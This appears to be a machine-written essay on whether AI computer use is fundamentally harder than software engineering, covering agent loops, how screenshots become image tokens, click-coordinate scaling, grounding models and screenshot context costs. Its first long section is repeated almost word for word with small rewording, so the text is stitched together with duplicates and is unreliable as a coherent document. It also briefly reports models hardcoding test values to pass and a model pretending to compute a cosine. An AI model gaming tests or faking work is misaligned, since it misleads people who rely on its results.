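# Is computer use fundamentally harder than software engineering for AI models?

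## The argument that screens are only more tokens

In AI research, computer use means doing tasks on a computer by reading the screen and clicking, scrolling and typing. The systems that attempt it run on large language models, which learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and now also accept images. By 2025 the same models wrote software well enough for many programmers to use them daily, but they still struggled to operate ordinary programs with windows, menus and buttons (a graphical user interface, or GUI). Researchers disagree about whether this gap reflects a deep difference between the two kinds of work.

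In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, why anyone should think good computer use systems were months away when the existing demonstrations were poor. He noted that Google had built a large language model in 2007, which in hindsight pointed towards today's systems but came long before the techniques that made them work. Patel suggested that computer use might be at a similar stage, with new methods, far more computing power and different kinds of data still to come.

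Douglas replied that he saw nothing "fundamentally different about computer use" compared with software engineering. His reasons, which he gave in a few spoken sentences, come to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Software can turn everything on a screen into tokens, the units that a model reads.
2. Models can see, and can draw bounding boxes around things in an image.
3. Models can reason over difficult concepts.
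4. Computer use differs from mathematics and coding only in being slightly harder to put into feedback loops.

Therefore, with enough effort, computer use falls too.

Douglas also gave dates for this and said that the laboratories had put coding first. Whether the argument is right doesn't depend on either point, but it needs careful examination because it goes from a claim about what a model can take in to a claim about what a company can train it to do.

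### What an agent does

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, or a vector (a list of numbers) that represents part of an image. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces more of them. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop where it observes something, acts, and observes the result.

Coding agents are the simplest example of the loop. One is OpenAI's Codex CLI, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes as a local software agent. According to the news report *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works*, the program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request, such as to run a shell command or read a file. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops making requests.

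Computer use follows the same loop. *Computer use tool*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, lists 17 actions the model can request, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking at given pixel coordinates, and typing a string. The developer's program performs the action on a virtual desktop and sends back the result, which for a screenshot is a picture.

Suppose a user wants to rename a spreadsheet column from "Amt" to "Amount". Each agent might do it roughly as follows, using LibreOffice, a free office suite.

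| Stage | Coding agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find the column | Runs a command that prints the first row as text | Takes a screenshot, double-clicks the file's icon, waits, takes another screenshot |
| Change it | Runs a short script that writes "Amount" into cell C1 and saves the file | Clicks at the position of cell C1, types "Amount", presses Return, then Ctrl+S |
| Deal with a surprise | Reads an error message | Notices a dialog box about file formats in the next screenshot and clicks a button |
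| Check the result | Prints the first row again | Takes a screenshot and zooms in if the letters are too small |

One model could follow either column of the table, since Anthropic's own starting example gives Claude a command line and a text editor along with the screen actions. The screen route does have more steps, though, and more places where an action can fail without producing an error message. Anthropic tells developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step. It also recommends keyboard shortcuts where dropdown menus and scrollbars cause trouble. But Claude can save round trips by sending a click, some typing and a screenshot request together in one reply.

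### Three meanings of "fundamentally harder"

Calling computer use fundamentally harder could mean that a model cannot represent or compute the task at all, perhaps because the image tokens lose a detail that matters or the screen changes faster than the model can respond. Evidence for this would be a model that succeeds when it gets the information as text but fails when it gets the same information as an image, even after engineers supply sharper images and much more training on screens. A system that uses only screenshots and performs as well as people would be evidence against it, at least for tasks like those in its test.

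They could also mean that the model has the capacity to learn the task but nobody yet knows how to teach it, because the known training methods fall short or need a kind of data that does not exist. In that case, returns would flatten as laboratories put more into the same method, then jump when somebody changed the method or found a new source of data.

People who call computer use fundamentally harder could also mean only that it costs more because it needs more engineers, practice environments and computing. If so, the same training methods should keep producing gains as spending rises, and a laboratory should be able to estimate the cost in advance. "Fundamentally" may not be the right word for an expense, but people do use it that way. Douglas concedes that computer use takes more effort but denies that it is harder in either of the deeper senses.

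A lack of data is a problem of money if a company can pay people to record their work, and a problem of knowledge if nobody knows what to record or how to train on it. Later in the same conversation, Douglas said that current algorithms would suffice to automate white-collar work given enough of the right kinds of data, so he seems to see it as a problem of money. Bricken went further and said that automation would pay for itself even if somebody had to spoon-feed every task to the model. He may well be right about the economics, but that doesn't tell us whether a model will cope with a program that nobody has prepared it for.

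### What follows from tokens

Screens can be turned into tokens, as the argument says, and a model needs its input in that form to learn from it. But this is no evidence that the model will succeed in learning, or that anyone can afford to train it. Engineers can turn encrypted messages into tokens as easily as novels, but a model that reads a million of these messages will still not predict the next one.

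Robots make a better test because Douglas discussed them directly. Camera images can enter a model as tokens just as screenshots can, and Douglas said most robotics companies already pair a visual language model, which handles general knowledge and longer plans, with a faster controller for the motors. Yet robots lag far behind coding agents. Douglas attributed the gap to data, because software engineering has the internet and GitHub, where programmers store and share code, while nobody has a comparable record of how people move during their day.

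That explanation is plausible, but it creates a problem for the argument about screens. If data explains why tokenised camera images have not given us capable robots, then data also matters for tokenised screenshots, and the four premises leave it out. The web holds a great deal of writing about software and far fewer recordings of people operating it. Patel (2025) made this shortage one of his objections in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Douglas partly conceded the point when he said that pre-training on every screen in America would allow very different training tasks from those the existing internet allows.

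Patel's own comparison with 2007 supports the same conclusion, and more strongly than he suggested. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models trained on up to two trillion tokens, with as many as 300 billion n-grams, which are short runs of words stored with a count of how often each occurs. Jeff Dean, a co-author, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google* that the team counted five-word runs across as much of the web as it could process and held the counts in the memory of 200 machines. The result was useful, cutting the time to translate a sentence from a night to about a tenth of a second. But Noam Shazeer, another Google engineer of the period, said he never felt n-gram models were going to be artificial intelligence.

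So in 2007 Google had both tokens and plenty of data. Its two trillion tokens were more than an eighth of the 15 trillion that Patel cites for Llama 3, a 2024 model, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Google lacked a suitable method. When a sequence of words is absent from the corpus, a table of counts contains only the counts of the sequence's shorter parts, and a bigger table has the same limitation.

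Dean's career also includes an example of the opposite. For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, he trained neural networks, the family of methods behind today's models, on a machine with 32 processors. He thought neural networks were the right abstraction, and he was right, but they needed about a million times more computing power to work on real problems. By his account, that power arrived around 2008 to 2010, so the lack of computing power held them back for nearly twenty years. Even if Douglas is right that computer use needs only effort, we can't conclude that it is "months away" without an estimate of how much effort it needs.

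### What changed between 2017 and 2023

Computer use has a longer history than the 2025 demonstrations suggest, and that history separates the three meanings fairly clearly. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents did web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Those agents could already take in a screen, but they still did badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes the paper as saying that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

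In his 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy said his work at OpenAI in that period, on an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, was "way too early". The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which means they tried things and training strengthened whatever led to a reward. An agent that presses keys at random almost never finishes a task and gets the reward, so training has almost nothing to strengthen. Karpathy thinks the field had to build language models first and then train computer-using agents on top of them.

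In 2017, computer use was harder in the sense that it needed a new method. I think this is the best historical evidence for Patel's side, and also for Douglas's, because that method now exists.

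## The argument that screens are only more tokens

In AI research, computer use means doing tasks on a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. The systems that attempt it run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and now accept images too. By 2025, the same models wrote software well enough for working programmers to use them daily, but they still struggled to operate ordinary programs through windows, menus and buttons (a graphical user interface, or GUI). Researchers disagree about whether this gap reflects a fundamental difference between the two kinds of work.

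In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, from May 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He asked why anyone should think good computer-use systems were months away when the existing demonstrations were poor. Google built a large language model in 2007, he said, which in hindsight pointed towards today's systems but came long before the techniques that made them work. He suggested that computer use might be at a similarly early stage, still needing new methods, far more computing power and different kinds of data.

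Douglas replied that he saw nothing "fundamentally different about computer use" compared with software engineering. His reasons, which he gave in a few spoken sentences, come to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Software can turn everything on a screen into tokens, the units that a model reads.
2. Models can see, and can draw bounding boxes around things in an image.
3. Models can reason over difficult concepts.
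4. Computer use differs from mathematics and coding only in being slightly harder to put into feedback loops.

Therefore, with enough effort, computer use will yield too.

Douglas also gave dates for this and said that the laboratories had put coding first. The argument doesn't depend on either claim, but it does assume that if a model can take in the input for a task, a company can train it to do the task.

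### What an agent does

A token is either a piece of text, often a word or part of one, or a vector (a list of numbers) that represents part of an image. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces more. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, so that it observes something, acts, and observes the result.

The loop is easiest to see in coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex CLI, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes as a local software agent. According to the news report *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works*, the program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request, such as to run a shell command or read a file. The program carries out each request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a final answer.

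Computer use follows the same loop. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, lists 17 actions the model can request, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking at given pixel coordinates, and typing a string. The developer's program performs the action on a virtual desktop and returns the result, which for a screenshot is a picture.

Suppose a user wants to rename a spreadsheet column from "Amt" to "Amount" in LibreOffice, a free office suite. Each agent might do this roughly as follows.

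| Stage | Coding agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find the column | Runs a command that prints the first row as text | Takes a screenshot, double-clicks the file's icon, waits, takes another screenshot |
| Change it | Runs a short script that writes "Amount" into cell C1 and saves the file | Clicks at the position of cell C1, types "Amount", presses Return, then Ctrl+S |
| Deal with a surprise | Reads an error message | Notices a dialog box about file formats in the next screenshot and clicks a button |
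| Check the result | Prints the first row again | Takes a screenshot and zooms in if the letters are too small |

The same model could work through the screen or through code, since Anthropic's own starting example gives Claude screen actions, a command line and a text editor. Working through the screen takes more steps, though, and gives actions more chances to fail without an error message. Anthropic tells developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step. It also recommends keyboard shortcuts when dropdown menus and scrollbars are hard for Claude to operate. However, Claude can save round trips by sending a click, some typing and a screenshot request together in one reply.

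### Three meanings of "fundamentally harder"

Calling computer use fundamentally harder could mean that a model cannot represent or compute the task at all, perhaps because the image tokens lose a detail that matters or the screen changes faster than the model can respond. Evidence for this would be a model that does the task when it gets the same information as text but fails when it gets a picture, even after engineers supply sharper images and much more training on screens. A system that performs as well as people using only screenshots would be evidence against this, at least for tasks like the ones in its test.

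They could also mean that the model has the capacity for the task but nobody yet knows how to teach it, because the known training methods fall short or need a kind of data that does not exist. Evidence for this would be returns that flatten as laboratories put more into the same methods and data, followed by a jump when somebody changes the method or finds a new source of data.

Or they could mean only that the task costs more because it needs more engineers, practice environments and computing. If so, the same methods should keep producing gains as spending rises, and a laboratory should be able to estimate the cost in advance. People do use "fundamentally" this way, though it is probably the wrong word for an expense. Douglas allows that computer use takes more effort but denies that it is harder in any deeper sense.

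A shortage of data is a money problem if a company can fix it by paying people to record their work, and a knowledge problem if nobody knows what to record or how to train on it. Later in the same conversation, Douglas said that current algorithms would suffice to automate white-collar work given enough of the right kinds of data, so he seems to consider the shortage a money problem. Bricken added that automation would be profitable even if somebody had to spoon-feed every task to the model. That may well be true, but it doesn't tell us whether a model will cope with a program that nobody has spoon-fed to it.

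### What follows from tokens

Screens can be turned into tokens, as the argument says, and a model can't learn from them otherwise. But this is no evidence that the learning will succeed, or that anyone can afford it. Engineers can turn encrypted messages into tokens as easily as novels, and a model trained on a million of those messages will still not predict the next one.

Robots make a better test because Douglas discussed them himself. Camera images can enter a model as tokens just as screenshots can, and Douglas said most robotics companies already pair a visual language model, for general knowledge and longer plans, with a faster controller for the motors. Yet robots lag far behind coding agents. Douglas attributed this to a lack of data, since software engineering has the internet and GitHub, where programmers store and share code, while nobody has a comparable record of how people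 move in daily life.

It is plausible that data explains why tokenised camera images have not given us capable robots, but this is awkward for the argument about screens. Data would then matter for tokenised screenshots too, and the four premises leave it out. The web holds a great deal of writing about software and far fewer recordings of people using it. Patel (2025) made this shortage one of his written objections in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Douglas partly conceded the point when he remarked that pre-training on every screen in America would allow very different training tasks from those the existing internet allows.

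The comparison with 2007 supports the same conclusion, and more strongly than Patel suggested. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models trained on up to two trillion tokens. They contained as many as 300 billion n-grams, which are short runs of words stored with a count of how often each occurs. Jeff Dean, who co-wrote the paper, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google* that the team counted five-word runs across as much of the web as it could process and held the counts in the memory of 200 machines. By his account, this cut the time to translate a sentence from a night to about a tenth of a second. But Noam Shazeer, another Google engineer of the period, said he never felt n-gram models were going to be artificial intelligence.

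So in 2007 Google had both tokens and plenty of data. Its two trillion tokens were more than an eighth of the 15 trillion that Patel cites for Llama 3, a 2024 model, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. But Google lacked a method for handling word sequences that were absent from its corpus. For such a sequence, a table of counts holds at most the counts of its shorter parts, and a bigger table has the same limitation.

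Dean's career also includes an opposite example. For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, he trained neural networks, the family of methods behind today's models, on a machine with 32 processors. He was right that neural networks were the right abstraction, but they needed about a million times more computing power to work on real problems. He said that power arrived around 2008 to 2010. The obstacle was simply a lack of computing power, yet it lasted nearly twenty years. So even if computer use needs only more effort, we can't conclude that it is "months away" without an estimate of how much effort it needs.

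### What changed between 2017 and 2023

Researchers were training agents on screens well before the demonstrations that Patel complained about. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents did web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Those agents could already take in a screen, but they still did badly. The Decoder's article *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes the paper's statement that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

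In his 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy called his work of that period at OpenAI "way too early". The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. An agent that presses keys at random almost never finishes a task, so training has almost no rewarded behavior to strengthen. Karpathy thinks the field had to build language models first and then train computer-using agents on top of them. So in 2017 computer use was harder in the sense that it needed a new method. Patel can cite that as a precedent, though Douglas can answer that the language models it needed now exist.

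AI agents matched people on small computer tasks even before chat models became dominant. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022) reports human-level average scores on MiniWob++, a set of over a hundred small tasks in a web browser, using reinforcement learning combined with recordings of people using computers. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) says that much of the earlier work on such agents relied on text drawn from a page's underlying code, which is not always available. Its own agent, after pre-training on pixels, used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and it beat human crowdworkers on the same benchmark.

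This shows that a model can represent a screen, at least for tasks of that size. However, the 2023 team started from about 1.3 million human demonstrations of 59 tasks, or some 22,000 per task, and the demonstrations averaged only about three steps. After dropping the poor ones, the team could convert 81% of the rest to its own set of actions, which had, for instance, no way to highlight text and drag it into a field. Collecting 22,000 demonstrations of renaming a column, and as many for every other command in every office program, would be impractical.

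### The premises that have to do the work

That leaves seeing, reasoning and feedback. Douglas called seeing solved because models can draw boxes around things. Computer use requires a more demanding skill, finding the screen position of the one control an instruction refers to, which researchers call localisation or grounding. Longer tasks require higher accuracy on each click. If an agent hits the right control 99% of the time and cannot recover from a miss, it gets through 50 clicks without error about 60% of the time; at 99.9% accuracy, the figure is 95%. Real agents can notice a miss and try again, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show why the ability to draw bounding boxes isn't enough to call seeing solved.

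For reasoning, Douglas could point to Anthropic's studies of what happens inside its models. Bricken described one in which a model had to choose a single question to ask about a sick woman at 20 weeks' gestation. The researchers traced how it inferred that she was pregnant, matched her symptoms to a particular complication, and picked a further symptom that would help confirm it. The ability is uneven, since Bricken also described a model that pretended to calculate a hard cosine without doing so. The medical question also gave the model the relevant facts, whereas a program's rules are often hidden, which is why Yu Su (2025), in *Computer Use*, calls the graphical interface a lossy rendering of a hidden program.

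Feedback matters most because Douglas admits a difference there. In pre-training, a model gets a signal at every token, based on how much probability it gave to the right one. In reinforcement learning, the signal may come only once, at the end of an attempt. Douglas says coding improved so fast because its signal is clean, since code either compiles or doesn't, and either passes its tests or fails them. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. Models still cheat, for example by writing the values a test expects into the code.

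How much harder such a signal is to get for computer use depends on the task. For the spreadsheet it is hardly harder, since a checking program can open the saved file and read cell C1. It is much harder for the example Patel pressed on his guests, doing someone's taxes, which includes deciding whether the champagne on a hotel bill was a business expense. But an agent working entirely in text would have to make the same decision. Part of the apparent difficulty of computer use is the difficulty of office work, and it would remain if every program had a command line.

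Douglas's argument also assumes, without saying so, that skills a model practises in some programs carry over to programs it has never practised in. He said that reinforcement learning had conclusively reached expert level only in competitive programming and mathematics, and then only with the right feedback loop. Extending that result to computer use in general requires the assumption. When Patel asked about taxes, Douglas kept answering that it depended on whether someone at a laboratory cared enough to train for it. Patel took this to mean that the model would not generalise beyond its training; Bricken thought that it could. How much effort is "enough effort" depends on who is right. If skills carry over, a laboratory can train on a sample of software and need little extra training for the rest, but otherwise it has to train for each new program, and again when the program changes.

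## How a screenshot becomes tokens and a click becomes text

Douglas's first premise, that software can turn everything on a screen into tokens, holds for a still picture of the screen. But the conversion takes several steps, and some discard detail that a person at the screen would see. Suppose the spreadsheet from the earlier example is open on a 4K monitor (3840 by 2160 pixels), with the heading "Amt" in cell C1. The agent has taken a screenshot and now has to click that cell.

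### From pixels to tokens

A picture of this size usually has to shrink first. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, explains that Claude computes one image token from each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. To find the number of tokens, divide the width and the height by 28, round each result up, and multiply the two. For Claude 4.7 and later models, a picture can be at most 2,576 pixels on its longer side and use at most 4,784 tokens. The 4K screenshot would need 138 × 78 = 10,764 tokens, so it shrinks to 2576 by 1449 pixels, which takes 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot fits without shrinking, at 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens.

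According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the exact rule is to use the largest size that keeps the picture's proportions and meets the limits on both length and tokens. Claude then pads the right and bottom edges with empty pixels up to the next multiple of 28. The token limit usually matters more than the length limit. Older Claude models allow 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. A scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels is short enough for them, but it would use 2,145 tokens, so it shrinks to 924 by 1307.

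A patch of 28 by 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 2,352 numbers. In a typical design, a neural network called a vision encoder turns this list into a vector, then passes the vector through layers that can add information from all the other patches. By the last layer, the vector for a patch showing part of the letter "A" can also encode that the letter belongs to a column heading.

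Some models then merge neighbouring patches to save tokens. Google's *Vision understanding*, which covers its Gemma models, describes a setting that caps an image at between 70 and 1,120 tokens. The system generates nine patches for each token in this budget, which is consistent with merging each three-by-three block of patches into one token. A budget of 280 tokens therefore allows up to 2,520 patches.

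The vectors must then be converted to the length the language model uses. *GoClick* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes this step for a small model that only locates controls. Its encoder produces L vectors of length h, and a learned projection changes their length to D, the length of the vectors that represent pieces of text. The model then processes the L image vectors and the S text vectors of the instruction as one sequence. Li and colleagues trained the encoder, projection and language model together on examples with known coordinates, so the encoder can learn to preserve the details needed for clicking if the image it receives still contains them.

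The model also needs each patch's position. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all these models, treats its input as an unordered collection unless its designers supply positions. Text positions are places in a sequence, but for images designers commonly encode a row and a column, which lets the model distinguish a button at the top left from an identical one at the bottom right.

OpenAI's patches are slightly larger. Its *Image input token and cost calculator* counts 35,344 patches for a 6000 by 6000 pixel image on GPT-5.6 at "original" detail. That is 188 × 188, which implies patches of 32 by 32 pixels. OpenAI rejects images of more than 30,000 patches, but a 4K screenshot has 120 × 68 = 8,160 and would pass at full size. At "high" detail, the 6000-pixel image shrinks to 2,500 patches, and OpenAI advises against this setting when a task needs precise coordinates.

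The table shows how these limits affect a toolbar icon that is 24 pixels wide on the 4K screen. The OpenAI rows are calculated from the 32-pixel patch size, and the "high" row assumes that the cap of 2,500 patches also applies to wide pictures.

| Model and setting | 1920 × 1080 screen | 4K screen | Icon width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models | 1,560 tokens | 1,560 tokens | 9 pixels |
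| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,691 tokens | 4,784 tokens | 16 pixels |
| GPT-5.6, "high" | 2,040 patches | up to 2,500 patches | about 13 pixels |
| GPT-5.6, "original" | 2,040 patches | 8,160 patches | 24 pixels |

### From the answer to the click

Claude requests a click by writing text. For cell C1, it writes the name of the action and two numbers, say 412 and 269, which are the distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. It produces these digits token by token, as it would in any other answer. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in October 2024 that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could give coordinates on a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do.

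The two numbers refer to the smaller picture, so the developer's program has to convert them. The screenshot was scaled by a factor of 2576/3840, or about 0.671, so the program divides both numbers by this factor and clicks at (614, 401) on the real screen. A Mac with a Retina display captures two pixels for every unit of pointer movement, so the program must also allow for that ratio there.

This arithmetic is easy to get wrong. On an older Claude model, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456 by 819 pixels because of the token limit. Anthropic warns that a developer who considers only the length limit would expect 1568 by 882. Clicks at the right edge would then land about 137 pixels too far left. A subtler mistake is to include the padding in the conversion. Near the bottom of the 4K screen, this moves a click by about 10 pixels, almost enough to miss a 24-pixel icon even when the model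 aims at its centre.

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* says that shrinking screenshots correctly before sending them improves results more than any other single change. A benchmark that scores only the final click doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong point or the program converted the right coordinates incorrectly. Some apparent vision failures may therefore be ordinary bugs that a developer can fix without any advance in AI.

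### Choosing a patch or a pixel directly

Writing coordinates as digits is a roundabout way to point at something, and several teams have tried to avoid it. *GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper from Microsoft and two universities, raises three objections to text coordinates. The model must learn to turn a place in a picture into digits, although nothing in its design connects the two. Any point inside a button is a good click, but training on one correct point penalises all the others. The digits also specify exact pixels, while the encoder works in patches.

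Their model writes a special marker token where the coordinates would go. An added component compares this token's vector, z, with a vector zᵢ for each patch and gives the patch a score of z·zᵢ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and the patches with the largest shares become the candidates for the click. In training, every patch that overlaps the target counts as correct, so the model does not have to predict the exact point somebody chose inside the button. A second, smaller model can check up to 20 candidates using the screenshot with a red circle drawn at each one.

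The team also tried training only the added component, which has about 100 million parameters, while leaving the original 7-billion-parameter model unchanged. With the checking model's help, this version performed about as well as the best earlier systems. The original image vectors must therefore have contained a lot of information about where the controls were, and part of the difficulty was extracting it.

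A patch may still be too coarse a target, since it can contain two small buttons. *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second choice. Its model takes the screenshot at full resolution and scores every image token, each of which covers 32 by 32 pixels. It then scores the 1,024 pixels inside the highest-scoring token and clicks on the best one. To train it, the team first built a slower model that searches by zooming. The slower model divides the whole screen into a four-by-four grid, keeps the best two cells, and repeats the process twice on enlarged crops with eight-by-eight grids. PixelOne learned to reproduce the results of this search without zooming.

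The second choice needed its own training objective, because a model can assign most of its probability to the right button and still miss. Suppose ten pixels inside the button each have a probability of 9%, and one pixel outside it has 10%. The button has 90% of the probability, but the click goes to the most probable pixel, which is outside. Tian and colleagues therefore trained the model to rank pixels inside the target above those outside it.

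PixelOne makes both choices in one pass through the model. A model that writes coordinates needs further passes to produce the digits and the text around them. The team measured an average of nearly 35 passes per target for GUI-Owl-1.5. Using one pass improves speed more than accuracy. The larger PixelOne-Pro averaged 83.8% across four tests at 0.43 seconds per target, while UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes its coordinates as text, averaged 85.0% at 0.58 seconds. Writing coordinates as text may be inefficient, but it doesn't seem to be what prevents models from using computers.

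### What the picture leaves out

A model can still detect an icon smaller than a patch, because the encoder uses every pixel in the patch. But shrinking the screenshot removes detail. The 24-pixel icon has 576 pixels at full size, 256 when shrunk to 16 pixels wide, and only 81 at 9 pixels wide. Training can help a model make better guesses from 81 pixels, but it can't help the model distinguish two icons that look the same at that size.

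Tian and colleagues offer some evidence that this matters in practice. GUI-Swift-4B, which shrinks large screenshots, located 89% of targets in a test on ordinary screens but only 29% in a test on high-resolution screens of professional software. The 4-billion-parameter PixelOne-Pro, which does not shrink them, scored 93% and 68% on the same tests. However, the two models also differ in design, and PixelOne-Pro had about 18 times as many training examples, so shrinking can't explain the whole difference in scores.

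An agent can recover small detail by zooming in. Anthropic gives Claude a zoom action that captures one region of the screen at full resolution and returns it as a new image. Zooming adds another image to process and sometimes another round trip. It also helps only if the model detects that it needs a closer look. If the heading "Amt" has blurred to look like "Arnt", the model may confidently read the wrong word and not zoom in.

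When the agent has its own virtual desktop, the developer can avoid the problem by making the desktop smaller. Anthropic recommends 1280 by 720 or 1024 by 768 pixels for general desktop tasks. At 1280 by 720, a screenshot uses 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens and the icon keeps all 24 of its pixels, but fewer spreadsheet rows fit on the screen, so the agent has to scroll more. An agent on somebody's own computer has to use the existing display. Anthropic notes that a 16-inch MacBook Pro captures 3456 by 2234 pixels. That would take 9,920 tokens, about twice the limit, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shrinks every screenshot automatically.

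Source code doesn't go through this process. A tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list, and joining them reproduces the file exactly. A model can still misunderstand a line of code, but "Amt" and "Arnt" reach it as different tokens. The graphical interface itself also leaves out some information, for people as well as models. A spreadsheet may display 1,234.57 when the file contains 1234.5678, or a row of hash signs when the column is too narrow for the number.

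A screenshot also leaves out everything that happens before and after it. If a message appears for two seconds between screenshots, the model never sees it. Sending the screen as an animation wouldn't help with Claude, which reads only the first frame. Sending a stream of separate screenshots isn't practical either, because ten full-size 1920 by 1080 screenshots per second would fill a 200,000-token context in about seven seconds.

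These gaps widen when Claude sends several actions in one reply to save time, because it gets no screenshot between a click and the typing that follows. If a dialog box opens after the click on cell C1, the word "Amount" may go there instead of into the cell. The program reports no error, because the typing worked. The next screenshot will probably show the dialog box, but Claude has to infer what happened from it.

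Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after each click to let the screen update, and Claude can ask for a wait of up to five minutes while a program loads. It can also press the mouse button, move the pointer, take a screenshot and only then release the button, so it can inspect a drag halfway through. These methods work when the screen stays still until the agent acts, so they don't help it judge whether an animation is smooth or catch something that moves. If computer use is fundamentally harder because the model never gets the information it needs, these tasks are more likely examples than any spreadsheet task. Coding agents also work from snapshots, since they see what a command printed and not what happened while it ran, but a program can often log what happened.

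### How much room screenshots take

In the 2025 interview, Patel listed image tokens as one bottleneck for computer use because they "take up a bunch" of the context, the limited number of tokens a model can take in at once. Douglas interrupted to say "it's not that bad."

According to an older copy of Anthropic's documentation, a full-size image then used about 1,600 tokens, which cost roughly half a cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a hundred images used 160,000 tokens. Images are sharper today, and a hundred screenshots of a 1920 by 1080 screen take 269,100 tokens on a current Claude model. The 200,000-token context that some Claude models still have holds 74 of these screenshots, with almost no space for anything else, and the million-token context that several developers now offer holds 371. Screenshots of the smaller desktops that Anthropic recommends take fewer tokens, and the company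 estimates 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot.

The agent loop raises the cost by resending the whole conversation with every request. The model reads one screenshot after the first step and two after the second, so by the hundredth step it has read 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 screenshots. At 2,691 tokens each, that is about 13.6 million tokens. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so the screenshots cost about $54 to read, compared with $1.08 if the model read each of the hundred only once.

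Developers have two remedies, which are caching and dropping old screenshots. With caching, the server stores its work on the beginning of a prompt, and the developer pays less when the next request begins the same way. For dropping screenshots, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and clearing the others every 25 turns. Dropping one every turn would shorten the prompt further, but it would also change the beginning each time and make the cache useless.

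The following table gives rough costs for the hundred-step task, assuming a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price. The costs exclude text, the model's answers and any charge for storing the cache.

| Method | Most screenshots in one request | Image tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every screenshot, no caching | 100 | 13.6 million | $54 |
| Keep every screenshot, with caching | 100 | 13.6 million | $6.40 |
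| Clear all but three every 25 turns, with caching | 28 | 4.1 million | $2.70 |

With both remedies, the largest request contains about 75,000 image tokens, which fits easily within the 200,000-token limit. Douglas's reply is correct for a task of this length if the developer manages the history properly. Without that engineering, the images cost about twenty times as much, so Patel had reason to worry.

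Dropping screenshots also has a drawback that the table leaves out, which is that the agent loses the information in them. If an invoice number appeared at step 5 and the agent needs it at step 60, it must either have written the number down or go back and find it. An agent that works only through the screen may have to reopen the program, find the invoice and take another screenshot. A coding agent's context fills up too, but it can usually recover a forgotten number by searching the file with one command. For its newest models, Anthropic also advises developers to let its server clear the screenshots, because deleting them on the developer's side invalidates the reasoning the model produced afterwards.

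## Finding one control on a full screen

An agent with a perfectly sharp screenshot still has to find the one control it needs. Researchers can test Douglas's claim that seeing is solved directly, by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and checking whether it points at the right spot.

### A test on professional software

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. To build it, the researchers asked people with at least five years' experience of a program to do their normal work while a capture tool ran in the background. When the expert pressed a shortcut key, the tool took a screenshot, and the expert drew a box around a control and wrote an instruction for it. At least two annotators checked every example. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as Photoshop,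 AutoCAD and Excel, and from everyday tasks in Windows, macOS and Linux.

A model scores a point if its click falls inside the box around the target. If it answers with a box of its own, the centre of that box counts as the click. A click one pixel outside the target scores zero, the same as a click on the wrong monitor.

The targets cover an average of 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot test, which used cropped pictures. On a 4K screen, 0.07% is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide. QwenVL, one of the models in the original test, worked with pictures 448 pixels wide, which would shrink that square to about nine pixels wide.

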